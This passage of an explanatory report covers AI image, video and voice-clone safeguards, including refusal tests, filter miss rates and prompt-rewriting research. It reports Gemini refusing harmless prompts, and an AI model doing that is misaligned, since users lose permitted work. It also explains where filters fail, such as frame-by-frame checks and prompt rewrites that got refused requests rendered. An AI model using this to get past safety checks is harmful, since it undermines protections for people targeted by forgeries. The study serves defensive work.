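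The 2024 results also suggest that whether a service accepted a request mattered more than how well it could draw. The eightfold gap between Grok and OpenAI's DALL-E apparently arose because DALL-E declined most of the requests, not because it was eight times worse at drawing. This is consistent with the Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Fake Image Factories*, in which four popular tools produced election disinformation in 41 percent of tests using a list of 40 prompts. Of the four factors in the product (attempts, acceptance, rendering and filter misses), these tests mainly measure acceptance.

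Better rendering makes the pictures more convincing. In *Google’s New AI Image Generator Is a Misinformation Superspreader* (2025), Chomnalez and Rubinson found that for three of the 30 claims they tested, Nano Banana Pro added credible details that weren't in the prompt. When they asked for a picture of a post by the chief executive of Cracker Barrel, an American restaurant chain, without naming her, the result included an account handle with her real first and last name. For an invented MSNBC broadcast, the picture included one of the channel's actual presenters.

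The analysts inferred that the model had searched for extra information to make the Cracker Barrel post realistic. If so, it could have run a similar search to check whether she ever wrote the post. The same information can improve a forgery or give the service grounds to refuse it, depending on how the developer trained the model.

The Brennan Center's October tests show that a company can reduce the problem without refusing everything. ChatGPT occasionally produced realistic fakes in the spring, but in October it consistently answered prompts about election fraud with cartoons. Its faster version drew the fake government memo as a cartoon, and the slower one refused to make it. Ahmed and Doyle (2026) retested six generators in *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever* and found real safety improvements at only one of the companies behind them. Gemini had dropped the visible watermark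 that it put on its pictures in the spring.

In the same month, however, NewsGuard's *Le nouveau générateur d’images d’OpenAI produit des images relayant des infox* (2026) reported that OpenAI's new generator had made pictures spreading false claims about midterm candidates in 80 percent of cases. Both results could be accurate, since a safeguard that turns ballot-stuffing scenes into cartoons may not apply to a realistic picture of a candidate in another embarrassing situation.

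Safeguards can also differ within a single conversation. According to Jordan News' *Investigation Flags ChatGPT on Fake News*, ChatGPT refused to write a misleading news article but made a fake picture to accompany it.

### Accurate instructions

Image generators can do harm by producing accurate instructions for making a poison, as well as by producing forged receipts and news photographs. Before releasing ChatGPT Images 2.0 in April 2026, OpenAI tested it with prompts designed to produce pictures, such as infographics, that could help a novice make dangerous substances, including biological toxins. A bioweapons expert examined the results and judged them, in "limited cases", accurate enough to potentially help a novice carry out harmful tasks.

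OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is its policy for AI capabilities that could create new risks of severe harm. In response to the expert's finding, the company set its safeguards as if the image model were "high capability" in biology. It wrote a version of its biological safety policy for images, which a reasoning model applies to everything that enters or leaves the generator. OpenAI also looks for repeated misuse afterward, partly with human reviewers, and suspends some accounts.

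The company tested the monitor on 772 pictures in this risk category. It reports that the monitor's recall and precision (the share of flagged pictures that are dangerous) were comparable to those of its similar systems for text, but doesn't give the numbers. The card also omits how many prompts the company tried and how many pictures worried the expert, so it's unclear how many "limited cases" there were.

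The finding still identifies a risk that comes directly from faithfulness and knowledge. A diagram with the wrong quantities or illegible labels would be of little use to a poisoner. Improvements that make a classroom diagram more useful, such as correct labels and correctly ordered steps, would also make a dangerous one more useful. OpenAI says that Images 2.5, the version released in September, further "improves infographic accuracy and layout".

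A nudity or violence filter would allow a picture that conveys dangerous biological information, since the picture may contain only boxes, arrows and text. To detect the danger, a monitor has to read the text and interpret the biology, which requires some of the same knowledge that makes the picture dangerous.

### Couldn't people already do this with Photoshop?

Ordinary editing software could produce most of the forgeries described above, and people were dishonest before image generators existed. UTS's *Can you spot a financial fake* (2025) cites a 2024 survey in which 24 percent of employees admitted to expense fraud and another 15 percent were considering it. According to PolitiFact's *Not the AI election*, many of the viral fakes in the 2024 American election were "cheap fakes", authentic material deceptively edited without AI.

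False claims often spread without any forged picture. PolitiFact cites Donald Trump's repeated assertion that illegal immigrants were being brought in to vote, and polling in which more than half of Americans said they were concerned about noncitizens voting. NewsGuard counted 432 appearances of 32 false claims about the 2026 midterms by 26 October, but EconoTimes' *Brennan Center Finds Only One Company Improved Election Safeguards* (2026) notes that NewsGuard doesn't say in its tracker that all of them involved AI.

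A fake does not always have to be exact to fool people. In October 2025, three Sora videos supposedly showing police detaining and pepper-spraying protesters drew millions of views with the Sora watermark still on them. Rubinson and Chomnalez found that many viewers seemed to believe the videos.

However, generators have clearly made forgery easier. An employee who alters a receipt by hand has to match the font, the spacing and the creases in the paper, but one who uses a generator can describe the receipt in a sentence. OpenAI says that the quickest version of Images 2.6 can make a picture in as little as six seconds at the low quality setting. *A guide to fighting AI-fueled AP/AR fraud*, in the Journal of Accountancy, says that "the competence barrier has eroded". Producing twenty invoices that agree with one another used to be tedious, but the article warns that a language model can supply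 a "ghost vendor", an invented supplier, with a long paper trail.

Smaller frauds become worthwhile when forgery takes less time. Few people would spend an hour forging a receipt for $100, but some would spend a minute on it. Fake receipts made from templates averaged $182 and those made with AI averaged $100, which fits this explanation, although employees may instead have learned which amounts escape review.

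It is harder to tell whether the total amount of forgery has risen. AppZen's figures show that AI now accounts for most of the fake receipts it catches, but this could be true even if forgers had only switched tools. If the number of template fakes had stayed the same while AI fakes rose to 70.8 percent of the total, there would now be about 3.4 times as many fake receipts as before. If every AI fake had replaced a template fake, the total would not have changed. AppZen could settle this by publishing the number of fakes per million receipts for each month since March 2025.

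The effect of a refusal also depends on who receives it. If ChatGPT refuses a professional forger's request, the forger can use Photoshop instead and lose an hour. A 14-year-old who is angry with a classmate probably doesn't know how to use Photoshop and may calm down before learning.

The biology infographics should be compared with what a novice could learn from textbooks and text chatbots, not with editing software, because Photoshop doesn't supply biological information. OpenAI's card doesn't include a comparison with textbooks or chatbots.

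## What changes when the output is video or a cloned voice?

A video generator has to follow instructions about what happens over time as well as how things look. Suppose the pupil who faked a picture of a classmate at a shop till asks for a ten-second video of the theft instead. The hand must go into the till empty and come out holding banknotes. The uniform must stay the same, and if the prompt includes a spoken line, the right person's lips must move with it. OpenAI's *Sora 2 is here* (2025) advertised the model as more physically accurate and more controllable than earlier systems, with synchronised dialogue and sound effects.

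Filters have more to examine in a video than in a still image. A ten-second clip at 24 frames a second contains 240 pictures, and the harm may not be visible in any single one. For example, a clip of a pupil stealing money from a till, played backwards, shows the pupil putting money in. Both clips contain the same frames, so a filter that judges frames one at a time would give them the same score.

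Sound can also change what a clip means. Ordinary footage of the classmate in a shop becomes an accusation if a voice says "that's the one who stole it". A transcript would catch those words but not a sarcastic or threatening tone. Each added check also makes its own mistakes. If separate filters for frames, sound and transcript each wrongly block 1 percent of harmless clips, with no overlap, together they block 3 percent.

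### Sora 2's safeguards

OpenAI released Sora 2 on 30 September 2025, along with an app for making short videos and sharing them in a feed. OpenAI filtered prompts, frames, scene descriptions and transcripts, and also used a reasoning model trained on the company's content rules to judge the finished video. Such a model could in principle follow a sequence of events, but the system card doesn't specify how many frames the model received.

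Much of the protection came from leaving features out. At launch, OpenAI restricted uploads of photographs showing realistic people and of all videos, and it did not let users create public figures from a written description. These limits stopped people from turning an uploaded photograph of someone into a sexual deepfake, which had been so easy with image editors. They also blocked harmless uses, such as animating an old photograph of one's grandparents.

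When a real person appeared with consent, additional classifiers checked for nudity, graphic violence and some kinds of fraud. OpenAI applied stricter thresholds to users it believed were under 18. Downloaded videos carried a visible moving watermark, and the company had internal tools for recognising video and audio made with its products.

To test the filters, OpenAI collected thousands of adversarial prompts from its testers and ran them through a version of the model that doesn't refuse. It then checked how the filters handled the resulting videos.

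| Category | Harmful videos blocked (%) | Harmless videos let through (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual content, no real person's likeness | 96.0 | 96.2 |
| Sexual content, with a real person's likeness | 98.4 | 97.6 |
| Self-harm | 99.7 | 94.6 |
| Violence and gore | 95.1 | 97.0 |
| Political persuasion that breaks the rules | 95.5 | 98.7 |
| Extremism and hate | 96.8 | 99.1 |

OpenAI's filters missed about one in twenty violent videos. For self-harm, they missed 3 in 1,000 harmful videos and blocked 54 in 1,000 harmless ones. For extremism, they missed 32 in 1,000 and wrongly blocked 9 in 1,000. OpenAI may have set a stricter threshold for self-harm because a single video could contribute to a death, or extremist videos may be easier to tell from harmless ones.

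These figures cover only the checks on finished videos. The prompt filter would have stopped some harmful requests earlier, and probably some harmless ones too. The table also has no row for impersonation or deception, where NewsGuard's false-news tests soon exposed a weakness.

### Likeness by consent

Sora had an opt-in feature for real people called cameos. Users recorded themselves in the app and controlled who could put their likeness in a video. According to MacRumors' *OpenAI Discontinuing Sora AI Video App* (2026), they could share their cameos so that anyone on the app could generate videos of them.

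Permission granted in advance can cover scenes the person hasn't thought of. Someone who shares a cameo so that friends can put them on a surfboard hasn't agreed to appear as a thief. The additional classifiers would catch a nude scene, but a video of that person stealing from a till contains neither nudity nor gore. The owner could reduce the risk by sharing the cameo with only a few friends, though a classmate who means harm may be among them.

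The service also had to recognise people who had never recorded a cameo, and it sometimes failed. TheWrap's *OpenAI Works With SAG-AFTRA, Agencies on Sora 2 Guardrails* reports that users generated footage of the actor Bryan Cranston during the invitation-only launch, despite a rule requiring performers to opt in. Cranston alerted SAG-AFTRA, the American actors' union, and OpenAI agreed to work with the union and leading talent agencies on stronger protections.

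Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, director of the performers' union SAG-AFTRA, said that rights holders could not feasibly find every possible use of their material (MPR News, 2025). Few people have a union to complain on their behalf, and a schoolteacher would find it even harder to discover a video of herself in a stranger's feed.

A dead person cannot record a cameo or refuse one. *Sora 2 and the Deepfake Dilemma* (2025), an article on a law journal's website, describes videos that users made of Martin Luther King Jr., the comedian Robin Williams and others. The ban on public figures evidently did not cover them. In October 2025 OpenAI paused depictions of King after his daughter Bernice complained that users were showing him in a "demeaning, disjointed" way, according to Fortune (2025).

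OpenAI said there were strong free speech interests in depicting historical figures, but that public figures and their families should ultimately control the use of their likeness. Engadget's *OpenAI suspends Sora depictions of Martin Luther King Jr* adds that other estates could ask the company to exclude the people they represent. OpenAI therefore required consent to depict living people but allowed depictions of dead public figures until someone objected.

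The dead should arguably be treated differently, because if every depiction needed permission, heirs could veto a critical film about a dictator, and nobody could give permission for Napoleon. But under OpenAI's rule a family has to find the videos and write to the company, usually after many people have watched them. King's estate has staff who can do this, while the parents of a murdered teenager probably have no such help.

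MacRumors suggests that the restrictions hurt the app commercially. People downloaded it more than a million times in its first week and a half, but the site says OpenAI's guardrails "killed some of the interest". That is plausible, since celebrity videos were part of the attraction, but novelty apps often fade anyway, and MacRumors gives no usage figures from before and after the change.

### The end of Sora

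OpenAI announced on 24 March 2026 that it would close Sora. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) reported that the company wanted to narrow its focus and that Sora was using a lot of computing power. OpenAI did not give deepfakes as the reason, though AP (2026) recalled the alarm that the app had caused in Hollywood. Axios' *OpenAI pivots from consumer hype to business reality* (2026) reported that OpenAI also decided against offering video generation in ChatGPT. The app closed on 26 April. OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* set 24 September as the closing date for the API, through which other companies' software could use the model.

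The Information's *OpenAI’s Plan To Revive Sora* notes that Google and xAI continued developing video generators. People who wanted to make deepfake videos could therefore use another company's generator, and the Tow Center's test with public figures had shown that some companies were less strict than others.

Sora may also return under another owner. In October 2026, The Information reported that OpenAI was negotiating with a start-up that makes AI video for filmmakers. The start-up's founders include the Hollywood executive Jeffrey Katzenberg and Bill Peebles, who used to lead OpenAI's work on Sora. 智东西's *OpenAI弃子变棋子，Sora借初创公司复活* (2026), a Chinese account of the report, says the start-up would adapt the model and sell software or services based on it. The two sides had not settled whether the start-up would receive the model's weights. If it does, it will have to license or replace OpenAI's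 filters and cameo system, which are separate from the model.

### Whose voice is it?

A request for cloned speech usually has three parts: the words, a recording of the speaker and a direction about style, such as "calm" or "urgent". A faithful result gets the words, voice and style right. In *Can You Tell It's AI?*, Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026) describe a commercial service, Play.ht, with separate controls for speed, expressiveness and similarity. They could also make its voices say "uh" and "um" by writing those sounds into the text.

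Any text filter should allow the sentence "It's me, please ring me back", but in a clone of a daughter's voice it could be the start of a fraud. The danger comes from combining the sentence with a recording of a particular person, and the service may not know whose recording it is.

In January 2024, an estimated tens of thousands of Democratic voters in New Hampshire received a call in President Biden's voice telling them not to vote in the state's primary. According to Barrington, Cooper and Farid's *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (2025), a political consultant paid a magician $150 to make the audio. The magician used ElevenLabs, a cloning service that costs as little as $5 a month. A filter might have stopped the script because it told people not to vote. But much of the call's authority came from Biden's voice, and the same words from an unknown caller would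 have persuaded few people.

### Can listeners tell?

Barrington and colleagues cloned the voices of 220 Americans with ElevenLabs, using only two recordings of each person. They played pairs of clips to 304 listeners and asked whether the same person was speaking in both. The listeners didn't know that some voices were artificial. When the clips came from different people, the researchers chose voices that sounded alike.

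In *VIPBench*, Tang and Groh (2026) ran a larger experiment with newer software. They cloned the voices of 100 public figures with the Cartesia Sonic 3 service and collected 124,876 judgements from 1,290 listeners, who compared real recordings, clones and blends of two voices. The table shows how often listeners in each experiment answered "same person".

| Clips in the pair | 2025 experiment, median listener (%) | 2026 experiment, average (%) |
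|---|---|---|
| Two real recordings of one person | 100 | 69 |
| A real recording and a clone of that person | 83 | 59 |
| Real recordings of two different people | 11 | 26 |

The newer clones were about as convincing as the older ones, although they scored 59 percent against 83. Listeners in the second experiment also doubted the real pairs, probably because Tang and Groh took them from separate interviews and podcasts, in which a person can sound quite different. A fairer measure is where the clones' score falls on a scale from the score for two different people (0 percent) to the score for one person (100 percent). On that scale, the clones reach 81 percent in the first experiment and 77 percent in the second. The comparison is rough because one column shows medians and the other averages.

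The voice clones in Tang and Groh's experiment varied in quality. For 26 percent of the pairs of recordings that included a clone, most listeners thought they were hearing two different people. These failures protect fewer people than they seem to, because a fraudster can listen to several attempts and use the best.

Barrington and colleagues asked another 300 people whether single clips were real or artificial. The listeners correctly identified 60.8 percent of the clones and 67.4 percent of the real voices, where guessing would give 50 percent. They did better with longer clips and with unscripted speech. Earlier studies, which used older or less advanced software, had found accuracies of 70 to 80 percent.

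Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025), in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, separated the ability to tell voices apart from a general tendency to answer "human". Their measure is

d′ = z(share of real voices called human) − z(share of artificial voices called human)

where z converts a share into a distance from the middle of a normal curve. A listener who can't tell the two apart scores 0. In one experiment, 50 British listeners called 62 percent of real voices and 58 percent of clones human, and the average d′ was 0.10, not reliably different from zero. Another 50 heard artificial voices that didn't imitate anyone. They called only 41 percent of these human, with an average d′ of 1.30. A recording of a real person therefore makes artificial speech much harder to recognise.

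Both experiments used the same real recordings, but listeners called 81 percent of them human when the alternatives were generic voices and only 62 percent when the alternatives were clones. Good clones apparently make people doubt real voices too, which could hurt a daughter who calls home because she really needs help.

Bhatti and colleagues tested something closer to a real scam call. They played 22 people the openings of fake calls about bank fraud, taxes and prizes, half read by people and half by generic Play.ht voices. Listeners correctly judged whether a voice was human or artificial only 37.5 percent of the time, which is worse than guessing. The clips used only two human and two artificial voices, so the result may depend on those four. The result also conflicts with Lavan and colleagues' finding that people can usually recognise generic voices, possibly because Lavan's team removed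 breaths and hesitations from every recording, while Bhatti's put hesitations into every script.

None of these experiments tested a parent listening to a clone of their own child. The speakers were strangers or public figures, and listeners did not pick the speaker's name from a short list in 78 percent of the judgements in Tang and Groh's study. Earlier research they cite found that people are better at matching real recordings of a voice when it is familiar. A parent might therefore notice a flaw that a stranger would miss, but a frightened parent on a poor telephone line might not.

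Technical experience doesn't seem to help people much in detecting AI-generated voices. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) cites a large study in which people who worked with information technology had no advantage, native speakers did better than others, and older people were easier to fool.

### Checking consent to a clone

If listeners can't reliably recognise a cloned voice, much depends on whether the service makes the clone in the first place. *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?*, published in March 2025 by the American product-testing non-profit Consumer Reports, assesses Descript, ElevenLabs, Lovo, PlayHT, Resemble AI and Speechify. It concludes that four of the six failed to take basic steps against unauthorised cloning.

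Consumer Reports' investigators used existing audio of one of its employees. At ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo, they only had to tick a box or make a similar declaration that they had the legal right to clone the voice, IT Brew (2025) reports. None of these four had a technical way to confirm that the speaker had agreed, according to Axios' *AI voice-cloning scams* (2025). A tick-box may help a company in court, but it doesn't stop anyone willing to lie. Descript and Resemble AI had somewhat better protections. Descript required a recorded statement of consent, though Consumer Reports judged that users could easily get round it. The assessment is more than a year and a half old, and the services may have changed their checks since.

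A recorded statement is useful only if the service confirms that the person giving it is also the person in the sample. To check this, speaker-matching software turns each recording into a list of numbers and calculates the cosine between the two lists, as CLIPScore does with a picture and a prompt. The service accepts the match if the cosine is above a chosen threshold. Four of the eleven models that Tang and Groh tested had an equal error rate below 2 percent. This is the error rate at the threshold where the software wrongly accepts different speakers as often as it wrongly rejects the same speaker.

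Voice clones can mislead voice-matching software more easily than they mislead people. For all eleven models, when a pair of recordings that included artificial speech got a high similarity score, listeners answered "same person" less often than for real recordings with the same score. Tang and Groh expect that a bank's voice check trained in the usual way would accept many clones as the customer, including some that people would reject. They suggest also training the software on listeners' judgements.

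The same weakness could help a service find voices it has blocked, such as those of presidents and film stars. It could compare each uploaded sample or finished clip with a list of these voices, and the software would notice many imitations. But a longer list would produce more false matches. If the software wrongly matches a harmless voice to any given name 1 percent of the time, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false match on a list of 100 names is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. The service would need a much stricter threshold, which would let more imitations through. The list also wouldn't include the daughter's voice.

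Services can also add an inaudible watermark to the audio, but someone answering the phone usually has no detector, and metadata attached to an audio file isn't transmitted during a call. Barrington and colleagues note that most detection methods work on finished recordings rather than live conversations, and that monitoring every call would raise privacy concerns.

All of these controls can get in the way of legitimate work. Consumer Reports mentions audio editing and narration as useful applications of cloning. An editor correcting one wrong date in a recorded interview would first have to ask the guest for a consent statement, which is a minor inconvenience. But an impressionist, or someone who happens to sound like a film star, might be unable to use the service at all.

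Consent checks are hardest on people who have lost their speech. Lavan and colleagues point out that cloning can give the devices these people use a better likeness of their original voice. But a patient who can no longer talk can't read out a consent statement, and the only samples may be old voicemails or a wedding video. If the patient's husband uploads them, the service receives a recording of somebody else's voice and no spoken consent, just as it would from a fraudster. It could accept a letter from a hospital instead, but staff would have to check that the letter was real. A person who expects to lose their speech through a slow illness can record the statement and the sample in advance, but someone who has a sudden stroke can't.

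## Can a harmful prompt be rewritten instead of refused?

Image services often expand users' prompts. In an example from Microsoft's *What is prompt transformation?*, DALL-E 3's rewriter turned "Watercolor painting of the Seattle skyline" into a paragraph with a setting sun, the Space Needle, green parks, Puget Sound and a snow-covered Mount Rainier. Google's Imagen models also rewrite prompts by default. Google Cloud's *Use prompt rewriter* warns that turning this off may affect image quality and how well the images match the prompt.

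A language model that adds details to a prompt, such as a mountain, can also remove a name or replace a character's gun with an umbrella. Of the four factors that determine how many harmful pictures a service delivers, rewriting mainly lowers the share of harmful requests rendered as asked. The service deliberately departs from the prompt, and the hard part is doing so only where the prompt would cause harm.

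### Names removed and people added

OpenAI built this kind of rewriting into DALL-E 3 in 2023. According to the *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), ChatGPT removed the names of public figures from prompts, described branded objects in generic terms and added detail to vague descriptions of people. In one of the card's examples, ChatGPT rewrote a prompt that began "Lebron James as a jockey, racing in Kentucky derby, masterful digital painting" to begin "A professional basketball player as a jockey, racing in the Kentucky Derby".

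The rewrite kept the riding, the race and the painting style, but removed James. That would matter to someone making a birthday card for a fan of his, but hardly to a user who only wanted an absurdly tall jockey.

An early version of DALL-E 3 sometimes drew public figures even when a description had replaced their name in the prompt. The Decoder's *DALL-E 3's system prompt reveals OpenAI's rules for generative image AI* quotes instructions meant to prevent this by ruling out revealing titles, so that a president becomes a "politician" and a pope becomes a "religious figure".

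OpenAI also relied heavily on refusals. It tested the launch version on 500 early-user prompts that were likely to produce public figures. ChatGPT refused 33.8 percent of them and the image component refused another 29.0 percent. A public figure appeared in 0.7 percent of cases, and the remaining 36.5 percent or so produced a picture without one. The test doesn't show how many of those pictures were safe because of the rewriting.

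The details that ChatGPT added caused other problems. Early users' pictures of people had mostly shown young white women, so OpenAI had ChatGPT specify a wider range of people when a prompt left this open. In one example, ChatGPT added a middle-aged Filipino man and a young white woman with freckles to a scene of tiny potato kings and their potato subjects. OpenAI acknowledged that rewriting could alter a prompt's meaning, introduce new biases and go against what the user wanted. When a second language model revised the prompts, their score on an internal test of OpenAI's guidelines rose from 64.0 to 75.3, but OpenAI launched without this step to keep the service simpler and faster.

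A few months later, Google's attempt at a similar aim drew complaints. In February 2024, three weeks after its Gemini app began making pictures of people, users objected to images of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings. They also complained that Gemini seemed to refuse requests for white people, according to Gizmodo's *Google Says It Got It Wrong Over Its AI Imagery* (2024). Fox Business' *Google admits its Gemini AI 'got it wrong'* reports that Google paused all of Gemini's pictures of people on 22 February.

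The next day, Prabhakar Raghavan, a Google senior vice-president, gave two causes for what had happened in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024). Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people, but the tuning failed to allow for prompts where a range was clearly wrong. Gemini had also become much more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless prompts.

Raghavan didn't explain what the tuning involved. Prompt rewriting is a reasonable guess, since OpenAI was adding ethnicities to prompts at about that time, but extra training could have had the same effect. Outside accounts concentrated on motives. Maginative's *Google Apologizes and Explains What Went Wrong with Gemini's Embarassing Image Generation* reports two explanations, neither of which identifies the technical fault: some critics blamed a "pro-diversity bias" in Google's culture, while others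 saw an imperfect attempt in good faith.

The historical pictures show why adding details only where the user left them out isn't enough. People who ask for a Viking rarely mention ethnicity because they think the word already implies it. A rewriter that looks only for missing descriptions would add an ethnicity anyway.

### Training a rewriter on the pictures it causes

OpenAI steered DALL-E 3's rewriter with written instructions. In *Universal Prompt Optimizer for Safe Text-to-Image Generation*, Wu, Gao and colleagues (2024) instead trained a rewriter in three steps, using the pictures that its prompts produced.

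1. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI language model, received 3,561 prompts likely to produce inappropriate pictures and wrote a harmless version of each. It refused some, which left 3,390 pairs.
2. A smaller language model, LLaMA, learned to imitate these rewrites.
3. LLaMA then practised on 842 further prompts. Stable Diffusion 1.4 drew ten pictures for each rewrite, and the training program rewarded LLaMA according to the results.

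In a slightly simplified form, the reward was

R = 5 · (1 − f) + min(c, 0.31) − β · d

where f is a classifier's confidence that the picture is inappropriate and c is the CLIP similarity between the picture and the rewritten prompt. The last term is a penalty that grows as the model's rewrites move away from those it learned to imitate, with d measuring the distance and β setting the strength.

Safety counts for far more than meaning in this formula. Lowering f by 0.1 adds 0.5 to the reward, while matching the text can add at most 0.31. Wu and colleagues set that cap because rewarding a closer match made the rewriter less safe and its training unstable. The matching term also compares the picture with the rewritten prompt, not the user's. If LLaMA rewrote every prompt to ask for a bowl of fruit, a good picture of fruit would get nearly full marks for both safety and matching, and only the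 penalty would discourage such rewrites.

On 300 test prompts, the rewriter reduced the share of inappropriate pictures from 49 to 24 percent. Imitation alone, without the third step, reduced it only to 38 percent. Because the reward and this test shared a classifier, Wu and colleagues repeated the measurement with a different one and found a similar drop, from 25 to 13 percent.

To see how much meaning survived, they used another matching network to compare the pictures with the original prompts. When they combined the rewriter with methods that steer the generator away from unsafe content, the score fell by an average of 12 percent. The drop is hard to interpret because a picture that leaves out the harmful part of a prompt should match that prompt less well, and a single similarity score can't separate this intended loss from the loss of harmless content.

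The rewriter also protected people only from the kinds of harm its classifier detected. One example prompt named a film actress and a Russian painting of a horse being bathed. The rewritten prompt described a "serene moment" and kept the actress's name, because the reward did not depend on whether she had agreed to appear.

A small trial on commercial services produced the most attractive result for users with harmless intentions. Wu and colleagues wrote 20 prompts that both DALL-E 3 and Midjourney refused. After the prompts were rewritten, DALL-E 3 produced pictures for 18 and Midjourney for 19. The researchers concede that safety and consistency with the user's text are "inherently conflicting".

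Later methods try to change less. VALOR, a 2025 system described in *Value-Aligned Prompt Moderation via Zero-Shot Agentic Rewriting for Safe Image Generation*, rewrites only prompts that it has classified as unsafe and checks each new version before using it. *Robust and Generalizable Safety Steering for Text-to-Image Diffusion Transformers* (2026) builds pairs of training prompts by removing the harmful action or attribute while keeping the subject, scene, lighting and viewpoint, and discards any pair whose main meaning has changed. *Test-Time Scaling for Safe Text-Guided Image Generation via Intermediate Clean Estimates* (2026) uses GPT-4o-mini to imitate Wu and colleagues' rewriter for a comparison, with instructions to return harmless prompts "unchanged, character-for-character".

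These rules are hard to follow when the sensitive word is the point of the request. *OVERT* (2025), a test of over-refusal in image generators, reports that replacing sensitive words often changed what the prompt meant. For example, a training poster on how to clean a wound is useless if the rewriter removes the wound.

### Rewriting only after an unsafe picture

A prompt with nothing objectionable in it can still produce a harmful picture, and a rewriter that receives only the text may find nothing to correct. *Iterative Prompt Refinement for Safer Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) therefore gives the rewriter both the prompt and the picture, and the rewriter changes the prompt only if the picture is unsafe.

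*DiSCO* (Zhang, Alfarra and colleagues, 2026) also acts only after the generator has produced an unsafe picture, but it keeps the user's prompt and searches for words to add at the end. It needs no access to the generator's internals, so a company could use it with a model it only rents.

The process starts when a detector flags the first picture as showing nudity. A language model proposes four possible tokens to put after the prompt, and the generator draws a rough picture for each version. Software then scores every picture:

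J = ½ · a − ½ · b

Here a is the picture's average CLIP similarity to eight safe pictures, and b is its average similarity to eight unsafe ones. The program picks both sets at random from 25 safe and 25 unsafe pictures that the same generator made and people labelled. It keeps the four best-scoring versions of the prompt, tries four more tokens after each and repeats this until the ending is 12 tokens long. The generator then makes a full-quality picture from the best prompt.

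This requires 180 rough pictures. On Zhang and colleagues' hardware, each flagged prompt took 72 to 140 seconds, while an ordinary picture took about six seconds at most.

They tested the method with adversarial prompts for nudity on four unprotected generators and on four versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4 with other safeguards. The average share of prompts that produced an unsafe picture fell from 32.9 to 18.8 percent. The relative reduction averaged 52.5 percent on the protected versions and 37.3 percent on the unprotected generators.

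Part of the improvement came from trying again. A separate test on Stable Diffusion 1.4 used 340 prompts whose first picture had been unsafe. With a random ending, 73.2 percent still gave an unsafe picture, compared with 63.1 percent after the full search. Random words and a second attempt therefore accounted for about 27 of the 37 percentage points by which the unsafe share fell.

A service could also block the first picture once the detector flags it, which would reduce the unsafe share to zero as measured by that detector. DiSCO's advantage is that the user may still get a picture. Judging by the averages, it produces an acceptable one for about 43 percent of flagged requests, and the service would have to check the new pictures and block the rest.

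To measure the effect on meaning, Zhang and colleagues compared the original and extended prompts, whose CLIP similarity averaged between 0.84 and 0.92, depending on the system and type of attack. This is weak evidence about the pictures, because the extended prompts still contain the original words, which would keep the similarity high even if the new ending dominated the result. They also added endings to 100 harmless captions, which lowered the match between picture and caption by 4.7 percent on the unprotected generators and 5.6 percent on the protected ones. In normal use, the method would change a harmless request only if the detector flagged it by mistake.

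The search occasionally found a safe picture by changing the subject. Some endings added Minions, the small yellow cartoon characters, which are so common in training data that they can take over a picture. These pictures count as successes for safety, although the user asked for something else. The researchers suggest adding a term to the score that rewards keeping the original meaning.

### Safe completions in ChatGPT Images 2.0

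OpenAI first developed safe completion for text answers. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, explain that earlier ChatGPT models learned either to comply in full or to refuse. Safe-completion training also lets a model give general help without the dangerous details. If even that would be unsafe, the model refuses, briefly explains why and suggests an alternative.

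During training, one model scores each answer for helpfulness, h, and another scores it for safety, s, both from 0 to 1. The reward is h × s. A very helpful but completely unsafe answer gets 0.9 × 0 = 0, while a safe but only partly helpful answer might get 0.6 × 1 = 0.6. Clear refusals and useful alternatives also count as helpful.

Yuan and colleagues give the example of a technical question about setting off fireworks by remote control. An older model, o3, answered it in full. GPT-5, which had the new training, told the user that it was leaving out the specific figures because they could enable harm, and pointed to professional standards and the manufacturers' data as places to find them.

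The researchers tested the method by training two versions of a model that differed only in their safety training, one with safe completion and one with refusal training. The safe-completion version gave safer answers to ambiguous requests. On malicious requests it was about as safe as the other version, and its safe answers scored over a point higher for helpfulness on a four-point scale.

OpenAI applied the idea to pictures in the thinking mode of ChatGPT Images 2.0 and compared it with the instant mode, which draws without reasoning first. It tested both modes with the same 3,112 adversarial prompts, covering all the kinds of harm it tracks. The thinking mode produced so few violating pictures that OpenAI ran the prompts again to collect more. An automatic grader judged each picture ten times, and the consensus determined whether the picture broke the rules. The table gives OpenAI's reported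 results, with the last row calculated from them.

| | Instant mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Pictures that broke the rules | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Of these, caught by the image check | 598 (87.3%) | 357 (76.9%) |
| Caught by the prompt check | 529 (77.2%) | 222 (47.8%) |
| Caught by the prompt check alone | 60 (8.8%) | 49 (10.6%) |
| Caught by at least one check | 658 (96.1%) | 406 (87.5%) |
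| Missed by both checks | 27 (3.9%) | 58 (12.5%) |
| Missed pictures as a share of all pictures | 0.87% | 0.84% |

The thinking mode produced less than a third as many violating pictures per attempt as the instant mode, but its filters let through more than three times the share of them. The two effects almost cancelled out, so in 10,000 attempts about 87 violating pictures would get through in the instant mode and 84 in the thinking mode. With samples of this size, chance alone could shift that difference by about 40 either way.

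If the filters had caught 96.1 percent of the thinking mode's violating pictures too, they would have missed about 18 instead of 58. OpenAI doesn't explain why they caught a smaller share. A likely reason is that the model and the filters catch the same obvious requests. Once the model has turned those into harmless pictures, the remaining violating pictures come mostly from subtler prompts, which are also harder for the filters to catch. The large drop in what the prompt check caught fits this explanation and suggests that a company can't estimate the combined benefit of two safeguards by assuming they fail independently.

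On these figures, safe completion did not make the finished service measurably safer. But the filters had to stop only about 590 violating pictures in 10,000 attempts, down from about 2,100, so more people presumably received a picture. Fewer violating pictures would also get through if a filter failed.

We can't tell whether users received useful pictures. OpenAI counts a picture as safe output if it follows the rules or if a filter catches it, so a sensible substitute, an irrelevant landscape and a blocked request all score the same. OpenAI could measure the difference by separating the permitted parts of each prompt from the forbidden ones and checking how many of the permitted parts appear in the picture. Tests such as GenEval 2 already divide prompts into parts.

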